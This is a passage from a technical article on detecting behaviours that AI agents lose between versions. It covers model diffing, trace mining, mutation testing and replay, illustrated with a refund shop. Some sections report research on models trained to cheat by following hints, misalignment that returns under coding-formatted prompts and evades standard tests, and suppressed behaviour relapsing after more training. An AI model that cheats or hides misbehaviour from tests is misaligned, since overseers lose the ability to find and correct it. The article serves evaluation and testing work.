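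In artificial data with known answers, this division recovered more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it also raised more false alarms. On real models, a single comparison can list thousands of such features. To check a candidate, the researchers strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs and see whether the model's answers change as expected. They found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. The DeepSeek model they compared it with lacked this feature. A company that replaced GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model would lose these refusals.

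Anthropic illustrates the idea with an editor who checks only the new entries in an encyclopedia, because only those can contain new errors. Such an editor would miss a deleted entry. The tool has a section for each model, so an auditor looking for losses has to read the old model's section as well as the new one's.

The refund shop faces other obstacles. If another company hosts its model, the shop can't see the activations. If the shop has only shortened the agent's prompt, both versions use the same model, so there is no second model to compare. Anthropic had not yet applied the tool to frontier models when it published the work in March 2026. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) also advises treating features that seem to belong to one model as hypotheses. A feature may be missing from the list even though the model can still produce the behaviour.

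*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the scores a model gives to each possible next token. The method runs the original and the retrained model over ordinary web text and counts which tokens the retraining boosts most often. For example, a model trained on documents about baking gives "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

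This design looks for additions, so it ranks the largest increases, and one variant sets all decreases to zero. Swapping the two models in the subtraction would instead list the words that the old version favoured, perhaps including "receipt" or "postage". That would be easy to try if both models divide text into the same tokens. But a list of words is weak evidence that the agent has stopped asking a question or expressing a doubt. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) found similarly fine-grained differences, such as which model better predicts "were" in "if you were".

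### From answers to whole traces

An agent's trace may contain tens of thousands of tokens, so a collection of traces is usually too long for any model to read at once. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), a system from Scale AI, divides the work among three kinds of agent. "Scouts" read a sample of traces and propose patterns. "Investigators" each test one pattern on all or much of the collection. An "orchestrator" decides what to examine next and writes the report. The agents work on the traces through Python code, which returns summaries and counts instead of the full text.

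The instructions to these agents contain rules about sample size:

- A scout should typically look at 50 to 200 traces.
- An investigator should not generalise from a comparison with fewer than 20 traces.
- Confidence is low below 20 traces, medium from 20 to 100, and high above 100.
- An investigator should repeat a close comparison two or three times with different samples.

These are rules of thumb. Twenty opportunities per version are enough to show that a behaviour has stopped completely, but far too few to show a fall from 95% to 80%. A "medium" label could therefore easily be too high.

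The instructions also tell scouts to look for steps that an agent should have taken but didn't. They warn that "search cannot match absence directly" and recommend the same reversal, in which the scout imagines the text that the agent would have produced if it had taken the step, searches for that text, and compares groups of traces. If the collection includes runs of the old version, the scout can take the text from those runs instead of imagining it.

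Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports help people. Twelve software engineers tried to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent's success rate rose from 27.0% to an average of 57.4% for the six engineers who had an *Insights Generator* report, and to 43.2% for the six who had a report from a simpler system. On a harder set of professional tasks, the difference was only two percentage points and could have been due to chance. Everyone in a group read the same report, so each study is more a comparison of two reports than of two systems. When experts rated individual findings, the two systems scored almost the same.

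None of this measures how well the system finds lost behaviours, because the test collections came from a single version of each agent and the main comparisons were between successful and failed runs. The paper does describe comparing model or prompt versions as a suitable use. An analysis cost about $44 on the two simpler collections and took 48 minutes, which is reasonable for a major update. It cost about $174 on the longer traces of the professional tasks.

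### Behaviours that never reach the sample

A model can't describe a habit that doesn't appear in the answers it reads. If the old version shows a behaviour in 5% of runs, the chance that a batch of 20 contains it at least once is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

One appearance among 20 messages will probably look like a coincidence, and the chance of two or more is much lower:

| Old runs in the batch | At least one appearance | At least two |
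|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

A larger batch helps less than the table suggests, because the model has to find perhaps five sentences spread over 100 messages. Pope and colleagues tried batches of 10, 20 and 30 answers per model and found no consistent effect on the number of confirmed differences. That test doesn't show whether the larger batches revealed rarer differences.

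Grouping similar requests works better. The gift question would appear in about one of 20 ordinary runs of the old version, but in about 19 of 20 runs on gift orders. Automatic grouping might sort requests by product and scatter the gifts across many groups. The shop can avoid this by also grouping requests by fields in the order record, such as gift status or payment method.

More runs don't help if no request calls for the behaviour. This is probably why both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about its users. Kempf and colleagues found afterwards that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. They then selected 513 of the most promising prompts from a pool of almost 20,000, but the retrained model still didn't assume a female user more often than the original. It did make the assumption when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Similarly,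 135 groups of statements about values revealed no differences in the unlearned model, while 50 groups of unfinished sentences revealed about ten.

### Whether losses are as easy to find as additions

None of these studies reports how often its method finds lost behaviours compared with added ones. Pope and colleagues created differences only by adding a persona to the second model. The step that proposes differences treats the two sets of answers almost alike, so swapping them should make little difference, and a lost persona would probably be as easy to find as an added one. But a persona can affect nearly every answer, while advice about postage is one sentence in some answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about losses that small.

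The real changes include some losses, such as the unlearned model's missing explanations and the newer Gemini's reduced use of narrative. These examples show that the methods can find losses, but not how many they miss, because nobody had a complete list of what the models had lost. Kempf and colleagues state that their measures can't assess differences that go undetected. *Insights Generator* has the same problem, since its developers built their reference list of patterns from the findings of the systems under test, so a pattern that every system missed would not be on the list.

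The choice of runs can also make added behaviour easier to find than lost behaviour. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026) compared an agent's traces on the same tasks before and after training. An AI agent looked for the point where each pair diverged, and the researchers checked its reports against the raw traces. They also used a program to measure behaviour in 731 pairs of coding runs. In one example, the agent before training read back its incomplete list of 44 books and declared the catalogue finished, while the trained agent checked that two views of the data contained the same 347 authors.

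The close reading concentrated on tasks that the old agent had failed and the new one passed. Those tasks are useful for learning what the training improved, but a habit that the training removed is more likely to show in tasks that went from pass to fail. The refund shop should read those pairs first, then a sample of pairs in which both versions passed. The missing postage advice would be in the second group, because the refund was correct both times.

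## Deleting steps on purpose to test the detection

To measure how many lost behaviours a method misses, you need a complete list of what the agent has lost. The refund shop can get this list by causing the losses itself. An engineer removes one known behaviour, runs the usual tests and records whether they detect the loss, then does the same with the next behaviour. Each removal is called a seeded deletion, and the share of deletions that the tests detect estimates how well they would detect an omission that their author didn't foresee.

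### Mutation testing

Software testers have worked this way for decades. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, credit the idea to Hamlet and to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it:

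mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test could kill it.

The statement-deletion operator removes one statement at a time. According to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), Untch proposed that this operator might be enough on its own. Deng, Offutt and Li (2013) checked this on 40 Java classes in *Empirical Evaluation of the Statement Deletion Mutation Operator*. They wrote tests that killed every non-equivalent deletion, then ran those tests against mutants of all kinds. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) sums up the evidence as favourable because deletion needs few mutants for the strength of the tests it produces, and few of those mutants are equivalent. The operator still does badly on some programs.

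Deletion is useful for finding unforeseen omissions because a tool can delete a statement without any information about its purpose. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle* cites a study by Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn that used deletion on 27 Java projects and found 722 "pseudo-tested" statements. Code coverage would count these statements as tested because the tests run them, but the tests still pass when they are deleted.

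Artificial faults are useful only if tests detect them about as often as real ones. Andrews and colleagues compared the two using 38 real faults from a program developed at the European Space Agency. On average, 5,000 random sets of 100 tests detected 77% of the real faults and 75% of the artificial ones, some of which were deletions. The rates are close, but only one of the eight programs they studied had real faults.

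### Editing recorded traces

The easiest way to delete a step is to edit a recording of the agent's run. The engineer takes an accepted run of the old refund agent and removes the policy lookup, its result, and anything that depended on it. If a sentence like "our policy allows returns within 30 days" stays in, a detector might react to that unsupported sentence instead of the missing step.

Editing recorded runs takes very little compute, since the agent doesn't run again. It can also imitate a partial loss. Removing eight of the old agent's 48 gift questions lowers the rate from 96% to 80%, and the shop can check whether its frequency comparison detects the drop. The shop should edit a second set of baseline runs, because comparing a set with an edited copy of itself would hide the normal variation.

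*BabelJudge* (2026) uses edited traces to test AI judges. One of its nine edits removes an intermediate reasoning step, and the judge should then prefer the complete trace.

*trajectory-judge* takes more care with the consequences of an edit. Its simulated refund desk has a scripted agent that always follows the procedure. The software changes one step in the list of calls and replays the list in a fresh environment, so every tool result is genuine. But it doesn't rewrite the closing message, so in 75 of 300 faulty runs the message gives the authorised amount although the desk paid a different one. A real agent tested on the same desk gave the amount it had actually paid in all 20 of its refund messages. The contradiction in the scripted runs gives a judge that reads the whole run an extra clue, so detection may look easier than it is.

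An edited trace also leaves the later steps unchanged, whereas an agent that really skipped the policy might then guess at a time limit or ask the customer for more details. In *TrajAD* (2026), a strong language model writes the rest of the run after the altered step. The result is more coherent, but the refund agent might have continued differently from that model.

### Disabling the behaviour at its source

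The alternative is to delete the line "read the refund policy before you decide" from the prompt, or remove the policy tool, and run the agent again, so that the new traces contain only steps the agent really took.

This costs far more. With 40 deletions, 50 requests and three runs of each, the shop needs 6,000 runs, or $300 at five cents a run. Bhardwaj calculates that testers could save 85%, on the assumption that they use only 30% of the possible kinds of change and that early stopping halves the number of runs.

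The deletion may also fail to remove the behaviour. A capable model might look up the policy without being told to, in which case a passing test hasn't missed anything. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) therefore checks each faulty prompt with an "activation probe", a separate request designed to trigger the fault. If the fault doesn't appear after five attempts, the method excludes it from the score. In Rehan's experiments, 87% of the intended faults appeared.

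Removing a tool can make the failure too obvious. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) took a lookup tool away from a customer-service agent, and the agent refused the request. Almost any test would notice that refusal, so the result reveals little about detecting silent omissions.

No prompt line or tool produces the gift question, so the engineer can instead add an instruction not to ask it. In Rehan's similar method, a language model rewrites the prompt so that the agent may, for example, skip identity checks.

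### When a deletion counts as detected

An ordinary program gives the same output each time, so one failed test is enough to kill a mutant. An agent can fail a test by chance. AgentAssay, the tool with the behavioural fingerprints, has rules for this. Bhardwaj defines twelve mutation operators:

- Four change the prompt. They swap a word for a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text or drop an instruction.
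- Three change the tools, by removing one, reordering them or making a description misleading.
- Two replace the model with a comparable one or a weaker one.
- Three change the input, by cutting it short, adding irrelevant passages or reordering its parts.

Dropping an instruction and removing a tool are the mutations closest to deliberately deleting a step. The tests kill a mutant if, on at least one request, the verdict changes between pass, fail and inconclusive, the pass rate differs significantly and by more than a set minimum, or the distribution of outputs or trace features differs significantly.

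For the skipped policy lookup, only the last condition is likely to help, because at most 4% of refunds go wrong. Whether it helps also depends on which features the shop records.

The definition does not correct for the number of requests. With 20 requests, each tested at 5% significance, an unchanged agent would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of counting as a killed mutant. AgentAssay also presumes a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference. If those trials use the same requests and measurements as the tests being evaluated, every deletion the tests miss could be excluded from the score, which would then be 100%.

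Bhardwaj publishes no kill rates for these operators. The paper offers a guarantee that a high mutation score means a good chance of catching real regressions, but this depends on the assumption that complex faults contain simple ones that the operators imitate. Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this assumption for agents at scale.

### Detection rates for agents

Kahani and Bagherzadeh did measure detection, using ten workflows in which several agents hand requests to each other. They applied 14 mutation operators to these workflows to create 1,084 mutants. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with 29,601 runs in total. Each test ran three times on a mutant and counted as detecting the change if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour, either in the sequence of tool calls and handoffs or in whether the agent completed the task.

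They compared three simple ways of choosing tests. One covered everything within two handoffs of the first agent, another was a random 10% of all possible tests, and the last had one or two tests per agent. These are the results for the operators that remove something:

| What was removed | Tests near the first agent | Random 10% | One or two tests per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | 100% | 71% | 85% |
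| A whole agent | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| A handoff between agents | 77% | 56% | 56% |
| An agent's instructions | 38% | 27% | 32% |
| A ban on using a tool | 28% | 19% | 20% |

The tests detected missing tools and agents fairly well, but failed to detect most cases in which an agent had lost its instructions. These cases are the closest to a silent omission, because an agent without instructions still has its tools and can keep answering.

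A fourth set, containing every possible test, necessarily scored 100% throughout, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that at least one of those tests could detect. They therefore excluded 10 of the 47 mutants with cleared instructions. Including them would lower the 38% to 30%.

Even these figures may be too favourable for an ordinary test suite. Every set of tests compared the agent's steps with those of the original, whereas many real tests check only the result. The rule of two runs out of three also allows false detections. If an unchanged agent departs from its usual sequence in 20% of runs, the chance that at least two of three runs differ is

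3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

Rehan reports much higher scores. A language model wrote tests from detailed specifications for four agents, and another model created five to seven faults for each agent. The tests caught between 86% and 100% of the faults on average, depending on the agent and the version of its specification. The whole process cost about $2 to $3 per version.

One of the faults that escaped closely resembles the refund agent's. An on-call assistant was supposed to consult a runbook, the written procedure for an incident, but the fault made it skip that step. The tests for the first version missed this in both trials that got as far as testing faults, while the tests for the second version caught it.

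With so few faults, the scores are imprecise. If tests catch six faults out of seven, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 97%.

### Forty deletions at the refund shop

Suppose the shop makes 40 seeded deletions and tries two methods on all of them. Its written checklist catches 12, and aligning the edited runs with reference traces catches 34. The Wilson interval, which AgentAssay also uses, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

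interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Method | Deletions caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| Trace alignment | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The shop should also compare which deletions each method caught. If the alignment's 34 include 11 of the checklist's 12, the two methods together caught 35. The five that neither method caught are probably the most useful result, because the shop can decide whether each one needs a new check or a new label.

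But a program that raises an alarm on every run would catch all 40 edited runs, so the shop also has to run both methods on unchanged runs. Suppose that on 40 unchanged runs the checklist raises no alarms and the alignment raises 14, mostly because the agent sometimes fetches the order twice. The alignment's false-alarm rate is then 35%. Its lead over the checklist also shrinks once false alarms are counted. The alignment's alarm rate is 50 percentage points higher on edited runs than on unchanged ones, compared with 30 points higher for the checklist.

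The shop can make the alignment more useful by counting an alarm as a detection only if it identifies the deleted step. Otherwise, an alarm about an extra order lookup could count as detecting a missing policy lookup.

*trajectory-judge* shows how misleading detection rates can be without this control. A small AI judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. A larger judge that saw only the customer's request and the closing message flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault that it couldn't have detected, because they left the message unchanged. When the study subtracted the judge's alarms on the matching correct runs, the difference was zero. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the correct runs.

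Even zero false alarms in 100 runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct if 5% of real runs were faulty.

The unchanged runs should also come from a real agent. In one kind of fault, the scripted agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy, and the study's eight original rules missed all 50 cases. A new rule that required the tools in a fixed order caught all 50 without flagging any of the 100 correct scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs in which a real agent had broken none of the original rules.

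A judge that rarely raises false alarms may still fail to detect missing steps. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions to school maths problems and asked four judges whether the answer followed. They flagged at most 3.3% of the intact solutions, but passed 78% to 99% of those with a missing step. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deletion. Some of these passes are defensible, since a reader can often work out the missing step and the judges were not told to check that every step was there.

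### Who should choose the deletions

If the author of the checklist also chooses which steps to delete, most of the deleted steps will probably be on the checklist. The score will then be high mainly because the author thought of the same steps both times. Somebody who hasn't read the tests should choose the deletions.

Rehan applies this rule to software, so the model that creates the faults never sees the tests. The separation is incomplete, because the test-writing model receives a specification that includes the list of faults to create. This may have raised the scores.

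If the person choosing which steps to delete has read the tests and looks for gaps in them, the detection score will be too low. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses two prompts to have a language model alter ordinary code. One includes the tests and an instruction to look for their blind spots, while the other leaves the tests out. Looking for blind spots helps improve the tests, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how many ordinary losses they would catch.

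People may also prefer faults that seem interestingly difficult. In the other seven programs that Andrews and colleagues studied, experienced engineers had created the faults by hand. The tests detected between 90% and 99% of the mutants on average, but only 63% to 93% of the hand-made faults. Much of the difference is probably because the hand-made set excluded any fault that 350 or more tests could detect.

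For the refund shop, the fairest method is to have a colleague list every behaviour in the old traces and draw 40 at random to delete. The shop can then report results for the serious ones separately, since failing to notice a missing identity check matters more than failing to notice a missing polite greeting.

### Behaviours that nobody can delete

A colleague can choose only listed behaviours to delete. If neither the colleague nor the event labels identify the old agent's advice to keep proof of postage, nobody will delete it, and the score can't show whether the tests would detect its absence.

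The shop can borrow from statement deletion by having a program remove each sentence of the old agent's messages in turn, including the postage advice. Nobody has to decide what each sentence is for. Many of these deletions would be trivial, such as a second "thank you", so somebody would have to review the ones that the tests missed.

This test can delete only what the log contains. If the log stores the names of tools but not their results, the program can't remove half of the policy text to see whether anyone notices. It also can't remove a response to a kind of fraud that no recorded customer attempted.

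## Deciding what a missing behaviour means

Suppose the refund shop's comparison shows no policy lookup in any of the new version's 60 test runs. The engineers still don't know whether anything is wrong, because the agent may be reading the policy without leaving a record, or it may have a good reason not to read it.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | At the refund shop | Test |
|---|---|---|
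| The behaviour still occurs, but the trace no longer records it | The logging software doesn't recognise the policy tool's new name | Check the policy server's own log |
| Another component now does it | A helper agent reads the policy and passes on a summary | Collect the traces of every component |
| The agent no longer needs it | The policy is now in the prompt | Compare decisions on requests where the policy matters |
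| The agent has lost it | The new model applies a 30-day limit from general knowledge | Rule out the other three, then restore the lookup and see whether decisions improve |

A recording fault is the easiest explanation to check, because the policy server keeps its own log. If the server received 60 requests during the 60 runs, the agent read the policy. Behaviours that leave no record outside the model are harder to check. In the Claude Code case of 2026, users and Anthropic disagreed about whether the model was thinking less or only displaying less of its thinking.

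A step can also move to a part of the system that the shop doesn't record. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a main agent can delegate work to subagents, and it receives only their final messages, not their tool calls. If a subagent reads the policy, the main trace contains a summary but no lookup. The shop should still check that the summary mentions the 14-day limit on opened electronics, because the main agent relies on the summary to decide.

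An agent may no longer need a step that made up for an older model's weakness. In a 2026 post on long-running coding agents, an Anthropic engineer explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it believed it was running out of context. The harness therefore periodically restarted the agent with a clean context and handover notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the restarts.

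One small experiment can separate most of these explanations. In a test copy of the shop, the engineers change the policy file so that the limit on opened electronics is 10 days instead of 14. They then submit two requests for opened headphones, one returned after 12 days and one after 20:

| What the agent relies on | After 12 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| The policy file, directly or through a helper | Declines | Declines |
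| A copy of the old policy in its prompt | Refunds | Declines |
| Only the general 30-day limit | Refunds | Refunds |

The engineers should repeat each request a few times, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. They should also confirm that the prompt contains the policy, because an agent that guessed a 14-day limit would give the same answers as one that had read the policy there. An agent with the policy in its prompt doesn't need the lookup today, but it will make mistakes as soon as the shop changes the policy file without updating the prompt.

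In the running example, the policy server received no requests, there is no helper agent, the prompt doesn't contain the policy, and the agent refunds both pairs of headphones. Together, these facts show that the agent has stopped looking up the policy.

### Restoring the behaviour by instruction

To find out what harm the missing lookups do, the engineers can add the sentence "Read the refund policy before you decide" to the new version's prompt and run the same requests with and without it. If the lookups return, the new model can still read the policy but no longer does so unprompted. If the agent then also decides correctly about the headphones, the omission was harmful.

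The extra sentence might have other effects, such as making the agent more cautious in general. A third set of runs with a harmless sentence of similar length, such as "Read the customer's message before you decide", would show whether any extra instruction has the same effect.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with coding agents. Many software projects contain a context file, which gives agents standing instructions. The researchers ran four combinations of agent and model with and without such files, on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less popular ones. With the files, the agents followed the instructions, explored more and ran more tests, and costs rose by over 20% on average. Files written by language models lowered success rates by 0.5% and 2% on the two sets of tasks, and files written by the projects' developers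 raised them by 2.4%, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

An instruction can therefore bring back a behaviour without any measurable benefit, but a large benefit may still have gone undetected. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) evaluated 288 runs and could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. A step that prevents one failure in 20 would have an effect well below that threshold.

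### Undoing changes one at a time

Suppose the shop's new version has a shorter prompt as well as a newer model. The engineers can undo one change at a time to find out which one caused the loss. The Anthropic engineer first made a radical cut to the harness, which lowered performance and made it hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time, which gave clearer answers. For example, Opus 4.6 could build an application without dividing the work into separate stages.

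This method can mislead when two changes cause a loss together. Suppose the old prompt told the agent to read the policy and the new one doesn't. The old model reads it anyway, but the new model does so only when told:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Reads the policy | Reads the policy |
| New model | Reads the policy | Doesn't read it |

Undoing either change restores the lookup, so each seems fully responsible. If the engineers start from the old version and make only one of the changes at a time, neither removes the lookup, so both seem harmless.

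Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the same problem for two steps within a run and resolves it with the Shapley value, which averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. At the shop, the first change added has an effect of 0 and the second has an effect of 1, so each change gets an average of (0 + 1)/2, or half the responsibility. Shah tested the method on an artificial example in which two of three steps caused the failure together. Those two steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about 0.

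With two or three changes, the shop can test every combination. Three changes make eight versions, or 480 runs at 60 runs each. The shop also doesn't need to settle which change caused the loss, since putting one line back in the prompt is much easier than going back to the old model.

### Replaying a recorded run with one part changed

When the engineers rerun a whole request, the agent may take a different path before it reaches the step they want to study. Replay avoids this by keeping the earlier part of the run fixed.

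*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, September 2026) presents a tool for this. The tool records the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. A developer can then replay the run using the recorded output for every step, without calling a model. In "cut-point replay", the developer runs some of these steps live with new code, while the rest return their recorded outputs.

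They tested it on six recorded failures:

- an agent used the order number to set the amount of a refund
- an invoice went out in the wrong currency
- a request for about $1,000 of shares became a sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000
- an email went to too many people
- a payout went to a substituted account
- an agent deleted a file that was in use.

Each of the six failures comes with a faulty version of the tool and a repaired version that blocks the action. In every case, the cut-point test failed with the faulty version and passed with the repaired one. It also passed after harmless edits. A simpler test that used recorded outputs everywhere failed every time, even with the repaired version, because it never ran the tool's code.

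Chawla and Koul also made 192 mutants of the repaired tools. The cut-point tests killed 51 and the simpler tests killed none. None of the 141 survivors let the dangerous action through. Of these, 110 behaved the same as the repaired tool on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have killed them. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label.

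The evidence is narrow. The six agents have only three steps each, the researchers wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, and fixed stand-ins replaced the language models. The benchmark therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it works with a real model, whose output varies from run to run. All six failures are also harmful actions that a tool should have blocked, rather than steps an agent has stopped taking.

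Chronicle would help with lost steps because its replay stops with an error if a step served from the recording runs more or fewer times than it originally did. The refund shop could run the new model live and take all tool results from an old run. The policy tool would then run zero times instead of once, which would trigger the error. If the agent read the policy after the refund, the count would still match and the replay would not detect the change.

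Replay can also measure harm. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents handle compensation for late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. For each of 62 failed runs, a language model chose one step and a replacement for the agent's action there. The software restored the situation just before that step, made the replacement and let the same agent continue five times. It also repeated the agent's original action and continued five times, as a placebo:

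repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

When the replacement made the agent read something it had skipped, success rose by 41.1 points on average. In 17 of the failures, the agent had never opened an attached image. These were easier to repair than failures where it had looked at the images.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless correction would have appeared to cause those recoveries. The 41.1 points apply only to runs that had already failed, and the researchers selected failures that the agents made repeatedly, so the figure doesn't measure how often a skipped document leads to failure.

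The refund shop can do the same with a run in which the new agent refunded headphones after 20 days. The engineers restore the state just before the refund, insert a policy lookup and let the agent continue from there five times. For comparison, they also repeat the agent's original action from the same state five times. If the agent declines the refund every time with the lookup and grants it every time without, the missing lookup very probably caused the mistake.

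The restored state has to match the original, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each state with a fixed procedure instead of a model. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position of the random number generator, and adding it made every copy match the original. The final grades had been identical throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Before changing anything, the shop should therefore replay an unchanged run and compare each step with the original.

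### A rare benefit disappears in an average

About 40 of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests fall under an exception, but many customers return opened electronics within 14 days anyway. Suppose the lookup changes the decision in only five of the 40 cases, or 1 request in 200. The engineers run 100 requests with the lookup and the same 100 without it. The chance that none of them is a request where the lookup matters is

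0.995^100 ≈ 61%

So the lookup will usually look unnecessary. Even if one such request turns up, the success rates will differ by only one percentage point, which anyone would attribute to chance. If refunds are otherwise correct 95% of the time, detecting a fall of half a percentage point needs about 31,000 runs per version, according to the formula for comparing two rates.

Whether to keep the step depends on the cost of each mistake as well as its frequency. Suppose a lookup costs 1 cent and a wrong refund costs $150. Skipping the lookup then has an expected cost of

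0.005 × $150 = $0.75 per request

Over 1,000 requests, the shop saves $10 on lookups and loses $750 in wrong refunds. The lookup is worth its price if it prevents at least one wrong refund in 15,000 requests ($0.01/$150). By the rule of three, the shop would need about 45,000 runs with no differences to show that the true rate is below 1 in 15,000.

Testing takes far fewer requests if the step could matter in each of them. Twenty requests for opened electronics returned after 15 to 30 days would show the harm almost immediately. The shop can then estimate from its order records how often such requests arrive. The same calculation may show that other steps are worth dropping. If fetching the order a second time costs 1 cent and avoids a $2 mistake once in 1,000 requests, it saves an average of only 0.2 cents per request.

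An Anthropic engineer found a similarly uneven benefit from a separate agent that checked finished applications. With Opus 4.6, the checker was an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could do reliably alone. On a harder task, building a music program, the checker found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. An average over mostly easy tasks would have made the checker look useless.

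### Confirming that an unwanted behaviour is gone

The shop may want a behaviour to disappear. Suppose the old agent sometimes promised customers their money within 24 hours, which the shop can't guarantee. The engineers change the agent, run 60 requests and see no such promise.

Sixty runs without a false promise are still consistent with a rate of up to 5%. That rate was low enough to treat the policy lookup as stopped, but here it would mean up to 50 false promises in 1,000 requests. More runs would lower the limit, but only for requests like the ones tested. The engineers know which requests call for a policy lookup, but they may not know what prompts the agent to make the promise, so they can't be sure their test includes it.

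*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how a standard test can mislead. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o in this way and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the standard questions, harmful answers fell almost to zero. When asked to format its answers as Python code, the model gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, so this particular result is weak evidence of a serious remaining problem.

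Mixing the two kinds of training data from the start made the difference much larger. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of the same questions with the coding prompt, so a tester who used only the standard questions would have approved the model.

An unwanted behaviour can also come back after more training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint to a wrong answer. They measured how often the hint turned a correct answer into the wrong one that it suggested:

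| Stage | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% |
| After ordinary training on correct answers | 5.9% |
| Then 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% |
| Or instead 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% |

He and colleagues propose a new training method that did better. It reduced cheating to 2.0%, and the rate then rose to 4.1% after training on the unrelated examples and 21.8% after training on the examples of cheating. Unrelated training did not always bring the behaviour back. In the smaller model Qwen3-4B, it raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%. It also hardly affected a second behaviour, harmful answers learned from insecure code.

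When a corrected behaviour seems to return after further training, some of the increase may not be a relapse. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) gave several corrected models further harmless training, and they became more likely to follow misleading cues, but so did the original model after the same training. For the Gemma models in the study, no clear relapse remained after subtracting the original model's increase. A test for relapse should therefore give the original model the same extra training.

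It is also hard to guess which training will bring a behaviour back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a Llama model "unlearn" the names of invented authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Questions worded like the forgotten questions but about different authors restored more of the names than questions about other facts from the same authors' lives. In one comparison, the same-author questions restored no names, while the same-wording questions restored some after a few training steps. A team that checked later training data only for related topics would have missed the questions that restored more names.

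OpenAI had a similar but less serious problem in a real product. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started to mention goblins in metaphors. The habit was most common in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures during training. Mentions fell when it retired the personality in March 2026, but rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had it. Training of GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding agent, Codex, and users can remove that instruction.

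The refund shop should keep the conversations in which the old agent made its 24-hour promise and replay them after every update, along with reworded and reformatted versions. If 300 such runs contain no promise, the shop can report a rate below about 1% for that kind of request and that version of the agent.

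## A real case: Claude Code from February to April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It reads the files of a software project, edits them and runs tests. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, and the company often updates the software around it. Unlike the refund shop, people who used Claude Code in early 2026 did not know when each version went live and did not keep every trace.

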